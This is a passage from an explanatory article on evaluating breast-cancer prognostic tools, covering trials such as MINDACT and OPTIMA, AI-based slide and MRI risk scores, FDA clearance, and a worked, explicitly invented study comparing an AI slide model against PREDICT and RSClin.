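| Aged 50 or under (464) | 93.6% | 88.6% | 5.0 (−0.5 to 10.4) | 0.54 (0.30 to 0.98) |
| Over 50 (894) | 90.2% | 90.0% | 0.2 (−4.0 to 4.4) | 0.82 (0.55 to 1.24) |

The two age groups include only women with hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancer. In the first row, the interval for the difference includes zero, but the hazard ratio, which uses the timing of all 150 events, suggests a real benefit. The difference compares the two curves only at year eight. About 15% of the women assigned to chemotherapy did not receive it, and about 11% of the others did, so the true effect of the drugs is probably somewhat larger than these figures.

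Piccart and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if doctors had followed one tool for all 6,693 women. At eight years, 91.3% would have been alive without distant metastasis under the clinical tool and 90.9% under the gene test. They report that the gene test would cut chemotherapy by 46% among women at high clinical risk. But following the gene test would also mean giving chemotherapy to the 690 women with low clinical and high genomic risk. By the enrolment figures, the number of women treated would fall from 3,369 to 2,562, a net cut of 24%. The 0.4-point difference in outcome is about 27 women, so the gene test would spare roughly 30 women chemotherapy for each additional metastasis or death. That difference is very uncertain, so the true ratio could be much better or worse.

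### The dispute over what it proved

Few dispute that women with a low genomic risk have a good outlook on hormone therapy alone, but there is disagreement about whether they can skip chemotherapy without losing some benefit. The *SEOM clinical guidelines in early stage breast cancer (2018)*, from Spain, treat the trial as strong evidence on prognosis but note that its comparison was underpowered and did not show that the test predicts benefit from chemotherapy. *The PROMISe* weighs the 1.5-point gain from chemotherapy known at the time against its harms, which it puts at about 0.5% for severe heart failure and 0.5% for acute leukaemia. The later gain of 2.6 points makes the trade-off less clear.

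*Using Breast Cancer Gene Expression Signatures in Clinical Practice* also concludes that MINDACT did not support a predictive role for the test, and the longer follow-up is consistent with that. If the test identified the women for whom chemotherapy works, chemotherapy should have had a larger proportional effect at high genomic risk. Its hazard ratio was 0.66 in the women with low genomic risk and 0.85 (0.53 to 1.37) in the randomised women with high genomic risk. These estimates are imprecise and the two groups differ in clinical risk, but they do not suggest the expected pattern. MINDACT did not randomise the women at high risk on both measures, who would have been the most informative group.

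The test is clearly prognostic. After adjustment for clinical risk, chemotherapy and tumour characteristics, women with a high genomic result had 2.13 times the hazard of those with a low one. *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions* reports that, among women with affected nodes and high clinical risk who had chemotherapy, 91.2% of those with a low genomic result were alive without distant metastasis at eight years, compared with 79.1% of those with a high one.

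The age split has had the most effect on practice. According to *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice*, the American Society of Clinical Oncology advises against using the test in women aged 50 or under. MINDACT alone only weakly supports a difference by age. The gain was 4.8 points larger in the younger women, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives an interval from −2.1 to 11.7. Piccart and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation because TAILORx found a similar pattern. They suspect chemotherapy helped younger women partly by shutting down their ovaries, which lowers oestrogen. Only about a fifth of these women had received a drug that does this directly.

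The clinical tool is the other weak point. The 60-year-old example patient, with a 2.2 cm grade 2 tumour and one affected node, would have been at high clinical risk in MINDACT, where the limit was a 12% risk of breast cancer death within ten years. PREDICT 3.0 puts her untreated risk at 3.4% for a diagnosis in 2017. That version somewhat understates untreated risk, but not by nearly enough to bring hers up to 12%. A trial comparing the gene test with PREDICT today would start with fewer women marked for chemotherapy, so the test could spare fewer women from it. Piccart and colleagues acknowledge that newer clinical tools might class fewer women as high-risk. They add that careful pathology could be as good as a gene signature for some patients, though they doubt that it is widely available.

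### OPTIMA and ASTER 70s

OPTIMA compared chemotherapy followed by hormone therapy with test-guided treatment, in which patients had chemotherapy only if their Prosigna score was above 60. All patients were at high clinical risk. CancerNetwork's *Prosigna-Guided Adjuvant Therapy Shows Noninferiority in ER+/HER2– Breast Cancer* (2026) reports the first results. At five years, 90.3% of the test-guided patients and 91.8% of the control patients were alive without invasive breast cancer. The hazard ratio was 1.03 (90% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.25), which met the trial's noninferiority limit of a 3-percentage-point loss.

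The test can easily look safe in that comparison, because the third of patients with high scores had chemotherapy in both arms. The result for patients with scores of 60 or lower is more informative. Their five-year rates were 93.6% without chemotherapy and 94.8% with it, with a hazard ratio of 1.06 (0.80 to 1.40). Even at the upper end of that interval, omitting chemotherapy would lower the rate by only about 2 percentage points. The ASCO Post reports that, in the same group, 96.0% of patients without chemotherapy and 97.0% with it were free of distant recurrence, with a hazard ratio of 1.17 (0.82 to 1.66).

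Median follow-up in OPTIMA was only four years, and 63% of patients had less than five. AJMC (2026) reports an investigator's view that a difference between the trial arms is unlikely to emerge later, since chemotherapy prevents recurrences mostly in the first five years. In MINDACT, though, a difference appeared only after year four. If it arose because chemotherapy reduced ovarian function, OPTIMA may not show the same pattern, because its premenopausal patients had to take ovary-suppressing drugs for at least three years (Clinical Advances in Hematology & Oncology). Results for smaller groups are still imprecise. In low-scoring patients with four to nine affected nodes, the hazard ratio was 1.19 (confidence interval 0.62 to 2.29).

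OPTIMA had no arm in which doctors used PREDICT, a free calculator, to decide who could skip chemotherapy, so it does not show how many patients PREDICT could have spared the treatment. Britain's health system will have to consider that gap when deciding whether the Prosigna test is worth its price. According to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy*, the trial's results will inform decisions on wider access. The trial received more than £5.7 million of public money and about £1.8 million from Prosigna's manufacturer.

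ASTER 70s (2025), the trial cited by Pilgram and colleagues, examined the opposite end of the risk scale. Chemotherapy did not improve survival in women aged 70 and over with high genomic risk. The trial did not randomise women with low genomic risk, so it cannot show whether the gene test picked the wrong women or whether chemotherapy does little for most women of that age.

### From gene tests to AI scores

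The evidence for ICM+, AI-PathClinRS, MI Clarity and the Ataraxis test comes from stored slides of women whose treatment these models did not influence. Gene tests once had only this kind of retrospective evidence, and it led researchers to start MINDACT. *Evaluating an AI-Based Prognostic Test to Guide Adjuvant CDK4/6 Inhibitor Selection* (2026) brings the Ataraxis test closer to a treatment decision by examining whether pathology data can improve on the purely clinical criteria that the NATALEE trial used to select patients for the drug ribociclib.

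An AI trial could copy MINDACT and randomise only women whose AI score disagrees with their existing test. The length of such a trial is a serious obstacle. MINDACT began in 2007 and published its first results in 2016, after Adjuvant! Online had closed, and developers may replace an AI model several times over such a period. Researchers could avoid some of this delay by using stored trial data. They can apply for MINDACT's data, which include the activity of genes outside the 70, and could use them to test a new gene-based model on women whose chemotherapy was decided at random.

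### TumorSight Risk

The FDA has cleared TumorSight Risk, software from SimBioSys that estimates recurrence-free survival at five and ten years in hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer. It combines a routine breast MRI with pathology and clinical data, and also gives a score from 0 to 100. Doctors can have the result before surgery, and the company is seeking insurance coverage, according to *ABC News' New FDA-cleared AI tool could help predict if breast cancer will return* (2026).

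OncLive describes a retrospective validation in 2,138 patients, of whom 183 had a recurrence:

| Risk group | Patients | Recurrence-free at 5 years | Recurrence-free at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,815 | 95.5% | 88.9% |
| High | 323 | 89.6% | 69.6% |

The hazard ratio between the groups was 2.81 (2.03 to 3.88), but most recurrences happened in the low-risk group. If every patient had been followed for five years, the groups' recurrence rates would mean about 34 recurrences in the high-risk group and 82 in the much larger low-risk group. The two-way split alone has a five-year AUROC of roughly 0.57. The full score should do better because it also ranks patients within each group.

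A hazard ratio also depends on the score cutoffs the developers choose, even with the same software and patients. The company reports five-year recurrence rates of 2.2% for scores up to 10 and 13.6% for scores of 58 or more. Comparing only those two groups gives a hazard ratio of about 6.6.

The hazard ratio of 2.81 compares high-risk with low-risk patients on one test. OncLive reports no comparison with PREDICT or a gene test such as the Recurrence Score. Either of those would also have split these patients into groups with different outcomes, and the hazard ratio could have been larger or smaller. Ordinary pathology can produce ratios of this size. In the Rotterdam model, having four affected nodes instead of none multiplied the hazard by 2.4.

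After adjustment for clinical factors, the hazard ratio was 2.18 (1.35 to 3.52). This is better evidence that the software adds prognostic information to those factors, but the gain in prediction may still be tiny, as it was for the prostate cancer patients from Cologne. The 70-gene test's similar hazard ratio of 2.13 in MINDACT doesn't show that the two tests are equal, because the patients, outcomes and cut-offs all differ.

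### What 510(k) clearance requires

The FDA cleared TumorSight Risk through its 510(k) process. A manufacturer using this route must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The manufacturer does not have to show that the device beats the best existing test or that patients live longer when doctors use it.

TumorSight Risk is built on TumorSight Viz, an earlier image-processing product from SimBioSys. The FDA (2023) found TumorSight Viz substantially equivalent to a predicate device, which the agency's record for *TumorSight Viz* lists as CADstream, another image-processing program. The FDA (2025) cleared a later version only for the uses stated in the application. According to another FDA letter on the product, manufacturers must also review and approve design changes, even those that need no new clearance. This rule matters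 for AI software because an updated model can give the same patient a different risk estimate.

Clearance therefore allows SimBioSys to sell TumorSight Risk for its stated use, informing doctors alongside other clinical and pathology findings. Clearance does not give doctors a reason to skip a gene test they would otherwise have ordered.

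## How to run a fair comparison

A doctor deciding whether a slide test could replace a gene test needs results from both tests on the same women. Researchers can get these results from stored tumour samples, and they make most of the choices that determine whether the study is fair before they calculate a C-index.

The following invented study goes through the steps in order. A company has trained a network to predict distant recurrence from a tumour slide and the woman's age, tumour size and grade. An independent team compares this slide model with PREDICT and RSClin. A real team could use the same calculations.

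### The decision, the threshold and the outcome

The team starts by defining the treatment decision, which determines the right patients, outcome and threshold. In this comparison, the decision is whether to add chemotherapy to hormone therapy for women with hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer and no cancer in the lymph nodes, the group the original RSClin covers.

The threshold should reflect what patients and doctors would accept. Van Calster and colleagues reject the common practice of picking the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, because it treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary treatment as equally bad. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, clinicians from several countries were consulted, and the discussions led to a range of 5% to 40%. In the invented study, most women want chemotherapy only if it lowers their risk by at least 3 percentage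 points. If chemotherapy multiplies the hazard by 0.78, as PREDICT assumes for breast cancer death, it lowers a 15% risk to 11.9%, a gain of 3.1 points. The team therefore sets the main threshold at 15% and also plots thresholds from 10% to 25%, which correspond to gains of about 2 to 5 points.

PREDICT estimates deaths and the other two tools estimate distant recurrences, so no single outcome suits all three. The team chooses distant recurrence within ten years of surgery, with death from other causes as a competing risk, because chemotherapy is meant to prevent distant recurrence and a study will record more recurrences than deaths. The team checks PREDICT's published percentages against breast cancer deaths, the event they describe. For PREDICT, it uses distant recurrence only to compare the tool's ranking of patients and its recalibrated risks with those of the other models.

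### The comparators and their inputs

PREDICT has to be the current version, 3.1, because an outdated one could lose for reasons unrelated to the slide. RSClin is the stronger opponent, but neither tool can show *why* the slide model does better or worse, so the team adds two Cox models fitted to the company's own training patients:

- a clinical Cox model with age, tumour size and grade, using curves for age and size
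- the same model with the network's slide score as one more variable

The company has to share its training data or fit both models to the team's specification. The slide scores for the second model should come from cross-validation, because a network's scores look too accurate in the patients it was trained on, and a Cox model fitted to those scores would give them too much weight.

The training set must also be large enough. Clift and colleagues calculated that regression with 100 candidate parameters needed at least 10,080 women and 1,452 deaths, but they found no standard way to calculate the sample size for their machine-learning models. A practical substitute is to train the network on a quarter, a half and all of the data. If its accuracy is still rising between the last two, it may do worse than the nomogram only because it had too few patients.

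The team then gives each comparator the inputs it was designed to use. For PREDICT, the team looks up the year of diagnosis, smoking status, and whether screening found the tumour. For RSClin, a laboratory runs the 21-gene test on stored tissue.

### The test patients

The test patients come from an eight-hospital trial of two hormone therapies in which nobody had chemotherapy. Their outcomes therefore show the risk of recurrence on hormone therapy alone, which a woman needs to know before deciding whether to have chemotherapy. However, women whose doctors wanted them to have chemotherapy never joined, so the trial includes few high-risk tumours. The study also cannot test RSClin's estimates of how much chemotherapy would help.

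None of these women's data can have been used to train any of the models. That rules out TAILORx and NSABP B-14, which supplied RSClin's data, and the east of England, which supplied PREDICT's. The team also checks which slides were used to train the network's encoder, because they may include a public collection without the team knowing. The European Society for Medical Oncology's *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)* (Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, 2025) rules out any overlap in patients, data sources or collection processes.

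Ideally, the validation patients would resemble those in current practice. This is difficult with ten-year outcomes, because the women must have had surgery at least a decade ago. Researchers can only describe how treatment has changed since then.

### How many recurrences the study needs

The precision of a C-index depends mainly on the number of events. By a standard formula for the AUROC, which works approximately for the C-index too, the standard error is about 0.3/√E. Here E is the number of recurrences, the C-index is near 0.70, and about a tenth of the women relapse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two models, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly:

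E = (2.8 × 0.3 / d)² × 2(1 − r)

Here, r is the correlation between the errors of the two C-indices, as in the Ataraxis comparison. A team can estimate r by bootstrapping a pilot sample.

| True difference in C-index | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1,250 | 780 | 310 |
| 0.05 | 450 | 280 | 110 |
| 0.10 | 110 | 70 | 30 |

The team wants to detect a difference of 0.05 and assumes a correlation of 0.5, so it needs about 280 recurrences. At a ten-year risk of 10%, that means 2,800 women. It includes 3,000, of whom 300 relapse. (For simplicity, nobody is lost to follow-up.)

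The comparison also needs enough events to assess calibration. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of observed to expected events by exp(1.96/√E), where E is the number of events, gives its approximate 95% interval. With 300 events, a ratio of 1 has an interval from 0.89 to 1.12. With 50 events, the interval is 0.76 to 1.32, which is too wide to tell a well-calibrated model from one that is off by a quarter.

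Published sample-size examples are worth checking. Aldea and colleagues write that 2,750 patients with 550 events would give an AUROC a confidence interval of ±0.047. For an AUROC of 0.80, the standard formula gives that sample an interval with a total width of 0.047, or about ±0.023. An interval of ±0.047 requires only about 690 patients with 138 events.

### Missing data and local adjustment

Some slides are too blurred to read, some tissue blocks hold too little RNA, and some records lack a grade. If each model skipped the women it could not assess, the C-indices would come from different groups. The team fills gaps in the clinical data by multiple imputation, without using the women's outcomes, and gives every model the same completed datasets. When a slide or gene test fails, the team uses the clinical Cox model's prediction for that woman, because her doctor would have only the clinical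 data. A second analysis covers only the women with complete data.

Next comes local adjustment. A model of the Cox type can be recalibrated from its percentages alone, even if its formula is secret:

log(−log(1 − new risk)) = a + b × log(−log(1 − old risk))

The team estimates a, which raises or lowers all the risks, and b, which spreads them out or draws them together. When b is 1, the adjustment multiplies every hazard by exp(a). The team estimates a and b from seven hospitals, applies them to the eighth, and repeats this for each hospital, so that no adjustment is tested on the women whose data produced it. The team adjusts every model this way and reports results before and after adjustment.

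Before linking any predictions to outcomes, the team registers a plan that fixes the version of each model, the outcome, the thresholds, the formula and time limit of the C-index, and the subgroups. Because a slide test is cheaper and faster than a gene test, the team will consider the slide model good enough if its C-index is clearly no more than 0.02 below that of RSClin. The plan includes this margin because one chosen after the results were known could be picked to fit them.

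### Reading the results

| Model | C-index | Observed/expected recurrences | Net benefit at 15%, unadjusted | Net benefit at 15%, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide model | 0.712 | 1.25 | 0.0151 | 0.0164 |
| Cox, clinical inputs and slide score | 0.710 | 1.25 | 0.0149 | 0.0161 |
| RSClin | 0.684 | 0.80 | 0.0102 | 0.0123 |
| Cox, clinical inputs | 0.664 | 1.25 | 0.0077 | 0.0091 |
| PREDICT 3.1 | 0.652 | Predicts deaths | Predicts deaths | 0.0076 |

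The slide model's C-index is 0.060 above PREDICT's. The clinical Cox model accounts for 0.012 of that gap, probably because its developers trained it on distant recurrence and on different patients. Adding the slide score to the Cox model gains another 0.046, and the network's own way of combining the slide with the clinical data adds only 0.002. Deep learning is therefore useful here mainly for extracting information from the image, since an ordinary regression can combine that information with the clinical data almost as well as the network does.

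The lead over RSClin is 0.028 in C-index, and the team uses the bootstrap to estimate how much of that could be due to chance. They draw 3,000 women at random with replacement from the 3,000 in the study, so some appear several times and others not at all. They calculate both C-indices on the same drawn women, subtract one from the other, and repeat the process with a new draw.

| Sample | Slide model | RSClin | Difference |
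|---|---|---|---|
| Original women | 0.712 | 0.684 | 0.028 |
| Draw 1 | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.037 |
| Draw 2 | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.011 |
| Draw 3 | 0.705 | 0.662 | 0.043 |

After 1,000 draws, the number Van Calster and colleagues used for their own intervals, the team sorts the differences and discards the 25 lowest and the 25 highest. The remaining differences give a 95% interval of −0.006 to 0.062. The formula gives the same answer. With 300 events and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.3/√300 = 0.017, and 0.028 ± 1.96 × 0.017 runs from about −0.006 to 0.062. Because the interval includes zero but stays above −0.02, the study has shown that the slide model is not worse than RSClin by more than the margin of 0.02, but not that it ranks women better.

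The predicted percentages need to be checked separately. RSClin predicted 375 recurrences and the slide model predicted 240, but 300 occurred, so RSClin's risks had to be lowered and the slide model's raised. After adjustment, a 15% risk becomes 12.0% for RSClin and 18.6% for the slide model. PREDICT predicted 165 breast cancer deaths and 150 occurred, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.91 (0.77 to 1.07), so its published percentages were about right for breast cancer death. The team also plots a calibration curve with a confidence band for every model, because the predicted total can be accurate even when a model overestimates risk for some patients and underestimates it for others.

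After adjustment, the slide model flags 568 women, of whom 127 relapse. Its net benefit is 127/3,000 − (441/3,000) × (0.15/0.85) = 0.0164, compared with 0.0123 for RSClin. The difference is 0.0041, with an interval from about −0.003 to 0.011. If the team had adjusted only the slide model, its lead over RSClin would have been 0.0062, about 50% larger. The slide model's net benefit is 0.0073 higher than the clinical Cox model's, so doctors would have to test about 137 women (1/0.0073) to find one more who will relapse, without treating any more women unnecessarily. A hospital can weigh that figure against the price of a slide test.

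### Hospitals and subgroups

An average over eight hospitals could hide one where the model fails. But each hospital has only about 37 recurrences, so the confidence interval for the difference between two C-indices is about ±0.10 at each one, and RSClin will seem better at some hospitals by chance. The team therefore pools the hospital results and reports a prediction interval for a new hospital, as Clift and colleagues did for English regions. A slide model's predictions also depend on the scanner, so the team rescans a few hundred slides on a second one and checks whether the predicted risks change.

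Calibration is the most important measure to check in subgroups, and the team checks it in women under 50, women with lobular cancer and the main ethnic groups. A subgroup with 60 recurrences is large enough to reveal an average predicted risk that is off by a third, but not one that is off by a tenth. A short list of subgroups fixed in advance is better than a long one, because among twenty subgroups one will probably look badly calibrated by chance.

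### What the guidelines require

Four recent documents cover much of this procedure, but they say surprisingly little about the choice of comparator.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction studies. Authors should justify the sample size, explain how they handled missing data, describe any recalibration, and give confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. They should also say where to find the protocol or state that they didn't prepare one. The checklist requires references to existing models and, "if relevant", the measures used to compare several models. Collins and colleagues stress that it covers reporting and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model, so a paper could meet every item after comparing its model with an obsolete version of PREDICT, provided the authors disclosed this. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI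 guideline* (2025) offers a tool for scoring how completely a paper follows the checklist.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the risk-of-bias checklist that many reviewers use. It has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they tested it, including whether test data leaked into training and whether the study assessed calibration and net benefit. Reviewers name a comparator when they frame their review question, but none of the 34 questions covers whether that comparator was strong. Reviewers also rate each model separately. If a study tests a new model and an outdated one correctly, they can rate both at low risk of bias even though the comparison is unfair.

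Aldea and colleagues set the strictest standard. Their panel of 37 experts requires developers of a new prognostic AI test to compare it with several validated prognostic markers from routine care, in an independent group of patients. That would rule out a study with no comparator. But a marker need not be a full risk model, so a comparison with grade and Ki67 might qualify, even though PREDICT or RSClin would be much harder to beat. The requirements do not mention recalibrating the comparator or fitting a regression to the same inputs.

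The sources conflict most clearly over which scores to use. Aldea and colleagues recommend the net reclassification index and the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) for comparing a new test with earlier models. The IDI is the difference between two models' discrimination slopes. A model's discrimination slope is its average predicted risk for patients who have the event minus its average for those who don't. Van Calster and colleagues classify the discrimination slope as improper, meaning that a wrong model can have a better expected score than the true risks.

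For example, suppose half of a group of women have a true risk of 10% and half have 30%. A model that predicts these true risks has an average prediction of 25% among women who relapse and 18.75% among the others, a slope of 0.0625. A model that exaggerates, predicting 0% and 40%, has averages of 30% and 17.5%, a slope of 0.125. The IDI is the difference between the slopes, 0.0625 in favour of the wrong model.

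Van Calster and colleagues have the better case on this point. They consider four results essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. They warn against 15 of the 32 measures they assessed, including classification accuracy and the F1 score, which are common in machine-learning papers. When they recalibrated ADNEX, its predictions became more accurate, but most of the summary classification measures got worse. Their guidance, since published in a journal as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), concentrates on yes-or-no outcomes, so survival studies also have to allow for censoring.

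### Cheaper and smaller designs

At about $3,800 per gene test, RSClin results for all 3,000 women would cost $11.4 million. Testing only the 300 women who relapsed and a random 600 of the 2,700 who did not would cost about $3.4 million. In the analysis, each of the 600 counts as 4.5 women, so the sample represents the whole group. The standard error of RSClin's C-index rises by only about 10%, because most of the information comes from the recurrences. The laboratory must not know which samples came from women who relapsed.

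Using women who already had the gene test in routine care would cost even less, but the score has usually influenced their treatment. If no gene results are available, the team can still compare the slide model with PREDICT and a clinical Cox model. That study would be useful but could not support a claim that the slide model can replace the gene test. A Recurrence Score estimated from the slide is no substitute for a laboratory result, because it would share the slide model's errors.

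Older records may lack some of PREDICT's inputs. The team can run PREDICT with the most optimistic and most pessimistic plausible values for those inputs and check whether the study's conclusion holds in both cases. Alternatively, it can refit PREDICT's formula using the available inputs, as Pilgram and colleagues did. Comparing the new model with the refitted version shows whether it improves on the formula, but not whether it improves on the tool doctors use.

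Having too few events is the hardest problem to solve. With 70 recurrences, the interval for a difference in C-index is about ±0.07, too wide to detect most plausible differences. Hospitals can pool their results without sharing patient records if each runs the same code and reports its own difference and standard error. Researchers with a smaller study can also test the narrower question of whether the slide score is associated with recurrence after accounting for RSClin, using a Cox model with RSClin's risk and the slide score as its only two inputs. With 70 recurrences, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an association if the hazard rose by 40% per standard deviation of the slide score, provided the score is unrelated to RSClin. Such a finding could justify a larger study, but even a clear association can improve prediction negligibly, as in the prostate cancer study.

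Waiting to run the comparison until doctors have adopted the model would provide plenty of data, but it is a poor alternative because treatment can then make an accurate model look worse, as with the Recurrence Score in TAILORx. Making a harmful model look accurate is a more dangerous error. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients and still have good discrimination or calibration after deployment. If doctors withhold an effective treatment from patients with a poor predicted prognosis, those patients do badly and the prediction appears correct.
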